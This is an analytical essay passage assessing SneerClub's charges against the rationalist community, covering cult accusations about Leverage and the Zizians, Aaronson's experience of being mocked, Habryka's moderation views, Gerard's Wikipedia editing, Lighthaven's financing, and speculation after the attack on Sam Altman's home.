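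Habryka explains the decision differently. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he says that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation, so a project had to be obviously safe, not just safe, to get money. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided. Moskovitz's own words sound more like a moral objection, though a donor can have both motives. Either way, a man who had paid for much of this work now agreed with the critics about tolerance. His view is further evidence of that tolerance, and he was well placed to judge it, but his decision doesn't show how many rationalists believe in race science.

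### Which features make a cult?

Critics who see cult-like behaviour usually point to a revered founder, a private vocabulary, an expected apocalypse and control over members' lives. Stacey's jokes about Yudkowsky are mostly about the reverence for him. In the Reddit thread on SneerClub's origins, another member compared rationalism to Christianity, with the singularity as the end towards which history is moving. The member, who took the idea partly from the philosopher John Gray, found the same pattern in Enlightenment liberalism, and Gray also applies it to communism. The pattern is therefore too common to distinguish a cult from an ordinary political movement.

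On his podcast, Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four, without distinguishing it from one that has them all. He grants that rationalists have strong beliefs that set them apart from the surrounding society.

Rationalists do have a private vocabulary, but that is weak evidence of a cult. In his 2024 essay *Rat Traps*, Han lists terms that rationalist bloggers overuse, such as "updating", "inferential distance" and "ugh field". He thinks the community is turning into something less edgy than a cult, "a fandom", in which everyone wants Scott Alexander's approval. Han read the blogs for years without going to a meetup or joining LessWrong, and nobody was controlling his life.

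The most informative inquiry is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), for which Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with the community's strangest groups. Brennan acknowledges being close to the subject, as the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Outsiders would have struggled to get the same people to talk.

Brennan finds that Yudkowsky has little interest in leading a cult. He stays out of efforts to organise the community, spends time with people who disagree with him and seldom tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. His Sequences are more troubling because Brennan thinks they implicitly promise readers an art of thinking that will solve their problems and let them help shape humanity's future. This promise attracts people who want an authority to remake them. Several interviewees said the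 Sequences contain the raw material for a cult.

Expecting an apocalypse doesn't prove that a group is a cult, because the prediction could be right, but it does affect how people live. Brennan describes rationalists who believe AI may soon kill everyone, can't get a job preventing it, and attach themselves to any project that might help. For some the belief was harmless or even useful. A man who had lived in an early rationalist group house remembered telling himself that the future of the observable universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program, and he did become a programmer.

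### Leverage, MIRI and the Zizians

Control over members' lives is easiest to find at Leverage Research, an independent organisation with ties to the rationalists. Its researchers tried to develop a complete theory of psychology and used it on one another. In "belief reporting", someone would firmly resolve to tell the truth and then say what they "really" believed. A person who was briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

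Later, some researchers became convinced that mental processes could pass from one person to another. They called these "demons", at first as a metaphor. By the end, rival factions were using occult rituals against each other. The researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, while Leverage provided meals, transport and help in mental-health crises. Some felt helpless after they left.

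Even Leverage doesn't quite fit the usual picture of a cult. Brennan's interviewees said that no single person was to blame and that some research groups stayed normal throughout, including one developing a cryptocurrency. Other rationalists made the isolation worse. Leverage's members had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer parties.

In 2021 Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote on LessWrong about MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches workshops on clear thinking. She compared both with Leverage and described secrecy about research and a belief that a few people might decide humanity's fate. Her testimony as a former insider was serious because MIRI and CFAR are much closer to the centre of the community than Leverage was.

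Brennan judges CFAR less harshly. Its staff sometimes blurred the lines between developing courses, managing people and giving therapy, but they mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour, while Leverage's sessions could last six hours or more.

Taylor also told Brennan why she thought people who prize independent thought end up in such groups. She said rationalists distrust ordinary experts, but some aren't good enough at thinking for themselves to do without them: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

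The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Brennan blames their beliefs more than any leader's control. For years they had promoted an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which they should always escalate when threatened. A man accused of one of the killings seems to have had little contact with the group's central figure beyond reading her blog. Brennan admits that this explanation is partly speculation, because the group has no former members to interview.

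The Zizians are poor evidence that the whole community is a cult. Leslie (2025) reports in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* that they came to despise mainstream rationalists and disrupted their events, and that somebody called the police to one of these protests. Their case more plausibly suggests that some rationalist habits can be dangerous. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever a belief implies, and a person who does so with a bad theory can do terrible things.

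Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen very strange groups, some of them harmless. One interviewee thought that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Testing this would require comparing the rate of dysfunction with that in similar communities, which Brennan doesn't attempt. The interviews do suggest that the good groups and the bad ones spent their time differently. Members of the bad ones remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled a plan to betray one's comrades. People in the group house did practical things, such as learning to drive and cooking.

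### The same charges from outside

By 2025, writers with no connection to SneerClub were making the cult charge to a general audience. Leslie argues that rationalist principles are mostly sound but become volatile in a close-knit, isolated group. He admires many rationalists and limits the charge to a few splinter groups. He takes much of his material from Brennan's article and most of the rest from press reports, so his article doesn't independently confirm it.

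Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, goes further and describes the entire movement as a church, with the Sequences as its scripture. Each December, hundreds of people in the San Francisco area fill a 490-seat hall for Secular Solstice, a ceremony with speeches about extinction and songs from a "Bayesian Choir". Kleske also cites Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who studies secular communities. Epstein points to the communal houses, founding texts and conversion experiences, and asks how much more cult-like the movement has to get. Most of these features would also describe an ordinary religious congregation. Kleske's claim that leaving means losing a social world is more worrying, but it would be true only of someone who lives and works with other rationalists, not of a reader like Han.

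SneerClub's members had been calling the rationalists a cult for years before these articles appeared, but it is hard to find anyone who credits them. Brennan doesn't mention the forum. Leslie credits Brennan and the *New York Times*, while Kleske relies on Epstein and on reporting by Ellen Huet of *Bloomberg Businessweek*. These writers could have reached the same conclusion without SneerClub, since the killings were national news.

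## What do rationalists say against SneerClub, and are they right?

The oldest complaint is that SneerClub's members are bullies. Yudkowsky made it before the forum existed, in the comment that gave the forum its name. In the text that LessWrong Wiki reprints, he suggests that clubs for picking on chosen targets attract people high in "Dark Triad" traits, psychologists' term for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and that these people keep coming back because the others congratulate them for each hit. He thought this could happen even when the targets deserved it, and that a club for sneering at religious people would fill up with bullies even though, in his view, God doesn't exist.

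He presented this as guesswork, with phrases like "I suspect" and "my best guess", and cited no evidence. His main examples were RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, and a forum for Harry Potter fan fiction. Members of both had attacked his work. He attributed the attacks to the members' characters and fear of losing status, and didn't discuss whether the criticism had merit.

Nobody seems to have tested the idea, which would mean giving a personality questionnaire to SneerClub's members and to a comparison group, perhaps LessWrong's users. The part about rewards is plausible anyway, since people on any forum write more of what gets approval. The part about personality fits less well with how members say they came to join. One person in the *r/SneerClub archives* noticed more and more former Slate Star Codex fans joining and thought that many might still be rationalists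 who had gone a step further. Disappointed fans can be cruel, but their disappointment, rather than a taste for cruelty, explains why they chose this target.

### A failed experiment

Some rationalists treat the presence of Yudkowsky's comment in the forum's sidebar as a confession. The question came up some time after the 2021 *New York Times* article, when a LessWrong user, as an experiment, asked the site's readers what basic thing they would tell r/SneerClub's users to bridge the gap between their worldviews. The user also posted the reverse question on r/SneerClub. Answers had to be "cringe-inducingly earnest" and free of jargon, but they could be condescending.

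According to one LessWrong commenter, a moderator of r/SneerClub shut down that half of the discussion. Someone posting as a SneerClub moderator then told LessWrong readers they were "obscenely delusional" and said the sidebar was sarcastic. The user later retracted the experiment.

The moderator was probably right about the sidebar, because people often adopt an insult as a joke. But as one reader pointed out, bullying and sarcastic bullying can feel much the same to the target.

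The LessWrong half went little better. One reader wrote that you might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw shit at you, and another replied that chimpanzees could at least learn sign language. The user who started the thread objected that this was a poor way to set themselves apart from SneerClub. The most earnest answer was that conventional wisdom had been embarrassingly wrong in every earlier era, so it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. Its writer also claimed that SneerClub's users care only about status.

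These replies are a problem for Yudkowsky's theory, because LessWrong's readers were themselves mocking outsiders for an audience that already agreed, and their behavior can be explained without the Dark Triad.

### Quotations and constructive criticism

In *Not the critic who counts* (2017), Aaronson complained that SneerClub's members take a sentence out of context and reinterpret it until a nerd looks like a right-wing villain. In one of his examples, a character in Yudkowsky's fiction remarks that another character seems to have no reason to be in the story. He says SneerClub took this to mean that Yudkowsky thinks people unlike himself have no reason to exist.

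If members really wrote that, their reading was ridiculous. But Aaronson paraphrases them mockingly, and elsewhere in the post he makes up a sneerer's reply to someone who remarks on the nice weather. When he again accused the forum of "bad faith" in 2019, a commenter objected that he had never provided any evidence.

In another of Aaronson's examples, members supposedly believed that rationalists who argued with neoreactionaries were probably neoreactionaries themselves. That is a bad inference, since people also argue with those they oppose, but the suspicion was partly right about Alexander. In a 2014 email that became public more than three years after Aaronson's post, Alexander listed race science among the things neoreactionaries had got right.

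Aaronson also complained that the forum offered nothing of its own. He had expected someone there to occasionally set aside Yudkowsky's faults and ask whether intelligences vastly smarter than humans are possible, what principle rules them out if not, and what such a being would want. "That never happens", he wrote. The awful.systems debate of September 2025 has since taken up these questions, and the member of the Reddit forum who advised a newcomer about AI safety discussed them too. Stacey's review of Aaronson's book is about as substantial as blog criticism gets. Aaronson's "never" is wrong, although short jokes are still far more common.

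The commenter Eli Schiff compared sneering to satire and said that criticism doesn't have to be constructive or useful to the person being criticised. He also called Aaronson's post itself a sneer. Aaronson answered that he welcomed harsh criticism of ideas, especially when the critic used it to build something better, but that sneering was almost by definition useless criticism.

Schiff is right that a critic can show that an argument fails without having a better one. This doesn't excuse misquotation, because misrepresenting a text doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. Schiff disagreed with most of what he saw on the forum and didn't find it funny, but he hoped someone there might be provoked into writing a substantive critique.

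Aaronson replied that he would be happy to read one. He added that serious critics of a field tend to get drawn into it, as he had been with the rationalists, because the thoughtful people in it want to talk to them. If so, people who only want to sneer will be overrepresented among the critics who stay outside, and rationalists may underestimate how much reasonable criticism they have already absorbed.

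### What the forum did to Aaronson

The best evidence that SneerClub harmed a target is Aaronson's 2019 account of giving up the forum. He had been spending hours a week reading it and lying awake wondering why two thousand Redditors hated him. In the comments he compared checking the forum to shooting up heroin. He traced the habit to childhood bullying, which had left part of him looking for proof that society hates people like him. He found that proof in SneerClub, whose members noticed his fear and ridiculed him for it.

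SneerClub's members knew that Aaronson was reading what they wrote and that it hurt him, and they carried on mocking him for being hurt. They could have criticised his opinions without mocking his distress. Members can reply that they weren't writing for him and had begged him to stop reading. Aaronson partly agrees, since he ends by saying that people who hate you online have only the power you grant them, but this doesn't fully excuse the mockery. His is only one account, from someone who describes himself as unusually vulnerable, so it doesn't show how other targets feel.

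In June 2025, just after attending LessOnline, a conference at Lighthaven, Scott Aaronson announced in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* that he had joined the rationalists, whom he used to defend as an outsider. He had held back partly because they seemed a little like a cult with Yudkowsky as guru, but at the conference he saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else. This is decent evidence about Yudkowsky, though Aaronson couldn't learn much about groups like Leverage from a weekend among the community's healthiest members.

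His deepest reason for not joining was fear that academic colleagues and strangers online would sneer at him. Mockery had therefore kept him out for years without changing his mind about anything. Deterring someone this way doesn't show that the group is wrong, because it would work just as well if the group were right.

Aaronson also asked how many of the sneerers lead lives as fulfilled as those of the rationalists he had met, and guessed "probably not many". Users of the awful.systems forum responded in a thread called *yes scott we know you are*. There Stacey offered a "Grand Unified Theory of Scott Aaronson", which was that Aaronson "doesn't have a theory of mind" and can't see that people with his background or interests might think differently. Stacey gave no examples. Like Yudkowsky with his claim about the Dark Triad and Aaronson with his about unhappy sneerers, he explained his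 opponents by a defect he had diagnosed from a distance.

Another exchange in the thread is relevant to the complaint about context. A member gave an unflattering explanation of the name of Aaronson's blog, then admitted they might be misremembering, or "taking what we said in hyperbole about it for the ...". Members of a forum can easily come to remember years of exaggeration as fact. In this case, another member found Aaronson's own posts about the name.

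Stacey was fairer when the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, turned out to contain Aaronson's name. In *The time I didn't meet Jeffrey Epstein* (2026), Aaronson wrote that an intermediary had approached him in 2010 about a research project that Epstein would fund. He forwarded the email to his family, his mother told him to be careful, and he never met Epstein. Stacey had searched the files himself and concluded that nothing in them made Aaronson look worse. He said Aaronson couldn't be blamed for a business lunch with the intermediary, and warned that rushing to condemn everyone who took one meeting would divert blame from the people most responsible.

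This undercuts Aaronson's 2017 claim that SneerClub would sneer at its enemies whatever they did, because Stacey had an easy chance to smear him and didn't take it.

Stacey changed his tone when Aaronson added a comment under the post. Aaronson wrote that in 2019 there had been "zero stories" of scientists refusing Epstein because of who he was, so anyone who now imagined they would have refused was almost certainly fooling themselves. He thought a short jail term for soliciting prostitution would not have sounded disqualifying to most academics unless they researched the details. Stacey quoted the comment at length, including that qualification, and replied, "Maybe you should find better friends." He cited a 2019 news report in which the physicist Ivette Fuentes recalled being offered money from a wealthy man convicted of a sex offence and refusing immediately, without knowing his name.

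Stacey has the better argument here. Fuentes was refusing an unnamed man, which isn't quite what Aaronson had in mind, but the conviction alone was enough for her. Aaronson's story also counts against his argument, since his family had looked up the conviction and his mother treated it as a reason to keep away.

### The "sneer attractor"

Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worries more about what sneering does to discussion than about its targets. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025) describes a "sneer attractor", a pattern that online communities tend to fall into, and names SneerClub as an example. He thinks good sneering depends on never saying exactly what is wrong, so that readers each fill in their own objection and seem to agree when they don't. Sneerers can also get by without communicating clearly because they aren't trying to build anything together.

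The opposite danger is the "LinkedIn attractor", in which members of a profession protect one another's reputations and nobody criticises anything. Habryka thinks many groups both praise insiders and sneer at outsiders.

The first part of his description fits SneerClub's loose use of the word "cult" well. It doesn't fit Stacey's review of Aaronson's book.

But Habryka's post was about someone on his own site. Said Achmiz was a prolific commenter whom many users valued for demanding definitions and examples. In most of the previous seven years, Habryka had spent about a hundred hours trying to change how Achmiz commented, and he now banned him for three years. Habryka argued that a critic can write a question in a fifth of the time an author needs to answer it properly. A critic who keeps asking, and hints that each answer is inadequate, can wear down almost anyone, and some authors then stop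 posting.

The fivefold figure is Habryka's guess, and he had no count of the authors who left. One reader did write that fear of Achmiz was perhaps an eighth of why they drifted away from LessWrong.

A friend of Achmiz argues in a long objection, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), that Habryka treats criticism as a punishment and rarely asks whether it was correct. In one disputed exchange, an essayist writing about yeast said the essay taught readers enough to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz pointed to cider-making instructions that said simple methods gave poor results. Habryka cited this as an example of insinuation without discussing whether Achmiz was right. The friend adds that Habryka didn't need to remove Achmiz from the whole site, because authors could already ban him from their own posts.

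The friend is right that judging a criticism requires looking at its merits, but a moderator also has to consider the harm a discussion does. A correct remark about cider may not be worth having if it leads an author to give up writing. We can't learn much from either argument about SneerClub's effect on LessWrong. Achmiz was a committed rationalist who explained himself when asked, and Habryka considered even Achmiz's worst comments better than SneerClub's. LessWrong's own members are enough to account for any sneering problem it has.

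### David Gerard and Wikipedia

Some rationalists think that one SneerClub regular, David Gerard, has damaged their reputation far beyond the forum. Gerard has been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004, has edited the site more than 200,000 times, and also helps run RationalWiki. In *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains (2024) says that Gerard gives interviews to journalists about subjects he cares about, then makes sure that quotations from the resulting articles get into Wikipedia and stay there.

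Most of the evidence concerns which publications Wikipedia's editors may cite. Once they agree that a publication is unreliable, an editor can remove references to it in bulk. Gerard did this on dozens of pages in a few minutes. TracingWoodgrains argues that he applies the standard unevenly. Gerard wrote of the *Huffington Post* on RationalWiki that "The truth is not in them", but called it a perfectly normal news organisation on Wikipedia. He wanted editors to avoid the libertarian magazine *Reason* wherever they could, because of issues almost fifty years old.

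These comparisons are a good reason to doubt Gerard's consistency, and readers can check them because Wikipedia keeps a public record of edits. They are weaker evidence that he controls Wikipedia's content. According to the article, other editors regularly supported him, and Wikipedia still treats *Reason* as reliable despite his efforts. TracingWoodgrains admits to having strong opinions and to watching the dispute from close by for years. TracingWoodgrains also looks for Gerard's motives in his private life, which has no bearing on whether he judged the sources fairly. Gerard declined to comment, saying it wouldn't be a productive use of his time.

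This doesn't make SneerClub responsible for what one of its members does on another website. The rationalists' reputation also seems to have suffered less than they feared. In 2025 Aaronson recalled that five years earlier he had thought the *New York Times*, RationalWiki and SneerClub might together destroy the community, but he now found it thriving.

### Two tests of good faith

Aaronson's most serious accusation in 2019 was that SneerClub's members had made bad faith an explicit principle. Two posts from the awful.systems forum, one about money and one about a crime, show how careful its members are with facts when they think the worst of someone.

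The post about money is by CinnasVerses, the regular who tried to work out who controls Lighthaven. In December 2025 CinnasVerses went through Form 990s, the annual financial reports that American charities must file. Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, runs Lighthaven but listed no physical assets for 2024. CFAR, the workshop charity, listed land, buildings and equipment worth $22,026,042, with secured debts of $20,848,988. Yet Habryka had said that Lightcone would start selling Lighthaven if it couldn't raise enough money.

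In April 2026 CinnasVerses suggested an answer. A court document from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX described a $20 million loan to buy and renovate the site. The lender was Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many rationalist projects. Slimrock held a deed of trust, which works like a mortgage. CinnasVerses concluded that donations to Lightcone help repay Tallinn's company, which could take the property if the payments stopped.

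The post quotes its documents and calls its conclusion a hypothesis. The loan and the security for it are well supported. Who owns Lighthaven is less clear, because CinnasVerses also quotes Habryka saying that a Tallinn company owns all the equity, which a mortgage lender normally wouldn't.

The post is weakest where it insinuates wrongdoing. It says that rationalist organisations told their members one thing and the tax authorities another, but another post on the forum explains that Lightcone's projects operated within CFAR until the end of 2024, so the property would naturally appear in CFAR's accounts. CinnasVerses also suggests that Tallinn may be claiming tax deductions for gifts that come back to him as loan repayments, but quotes no record of such deductions. The post is hostile and makes a few unfair inferences, but someone acting in bad faith would be unlikely to include the quotation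 from Habryka that complicates the theory.

The post about a crime is much worse. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Another member opened a thread saying it was "extremely likely" that the attacker was a LessWrong reader, "or at least radicalized by that sort of thinking". The member admitted in the same post that not much else seemed to be known.

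The first version of The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that the attacker and motive were unknown. Altman suspected a link to a critical magazine profile. Within two days of the attack, reporters had found essays in which the accused warned that AI could wipe out humanity. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that court documents also mention his writing about "our impending extinction".

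The member had therefore guessed correctly what the accused feared. The evidence for a link to LessWrong is weaker. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the accused had posted in the public forums of two protest groups that oppose advanced AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Neither Goldman nor The Decoder mentions LessWrong. A summary of The Guardian's *How a Fiery Attack on Sam Altman's Home Unfolded* (2026) connects his manifesto with theories like Yudkowsky's, which gives some support to the vaguer half of the claim. But people can now pick up those ideas from a bestselling book or a protest group without visiting LessWrong.

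Some unlikely people made accusations similar to SneerClub's. According to NonZero Newsletter, OpenAI's head of global policy also blamed the "Doomers", and a White House adviser pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Influence of this kind is hard to establish. The case had not gone to trial by July, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for a preliminary hearing.

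After reports of a shooting at Altman's house, the member edited the post to wonder whether this was a "false flag" (a staged attack), because the bottle hadn't broken the first time. The Decoder had reported that security staff put out a fire and that cameras recorded the whole thing. The member offered no evidence that the attack was staged.

Nothing in either post suggests that its writer was lying. The fault in the thread about the attack is the more ordinary one of stating a suspicion far too confidently because it suits the audience.
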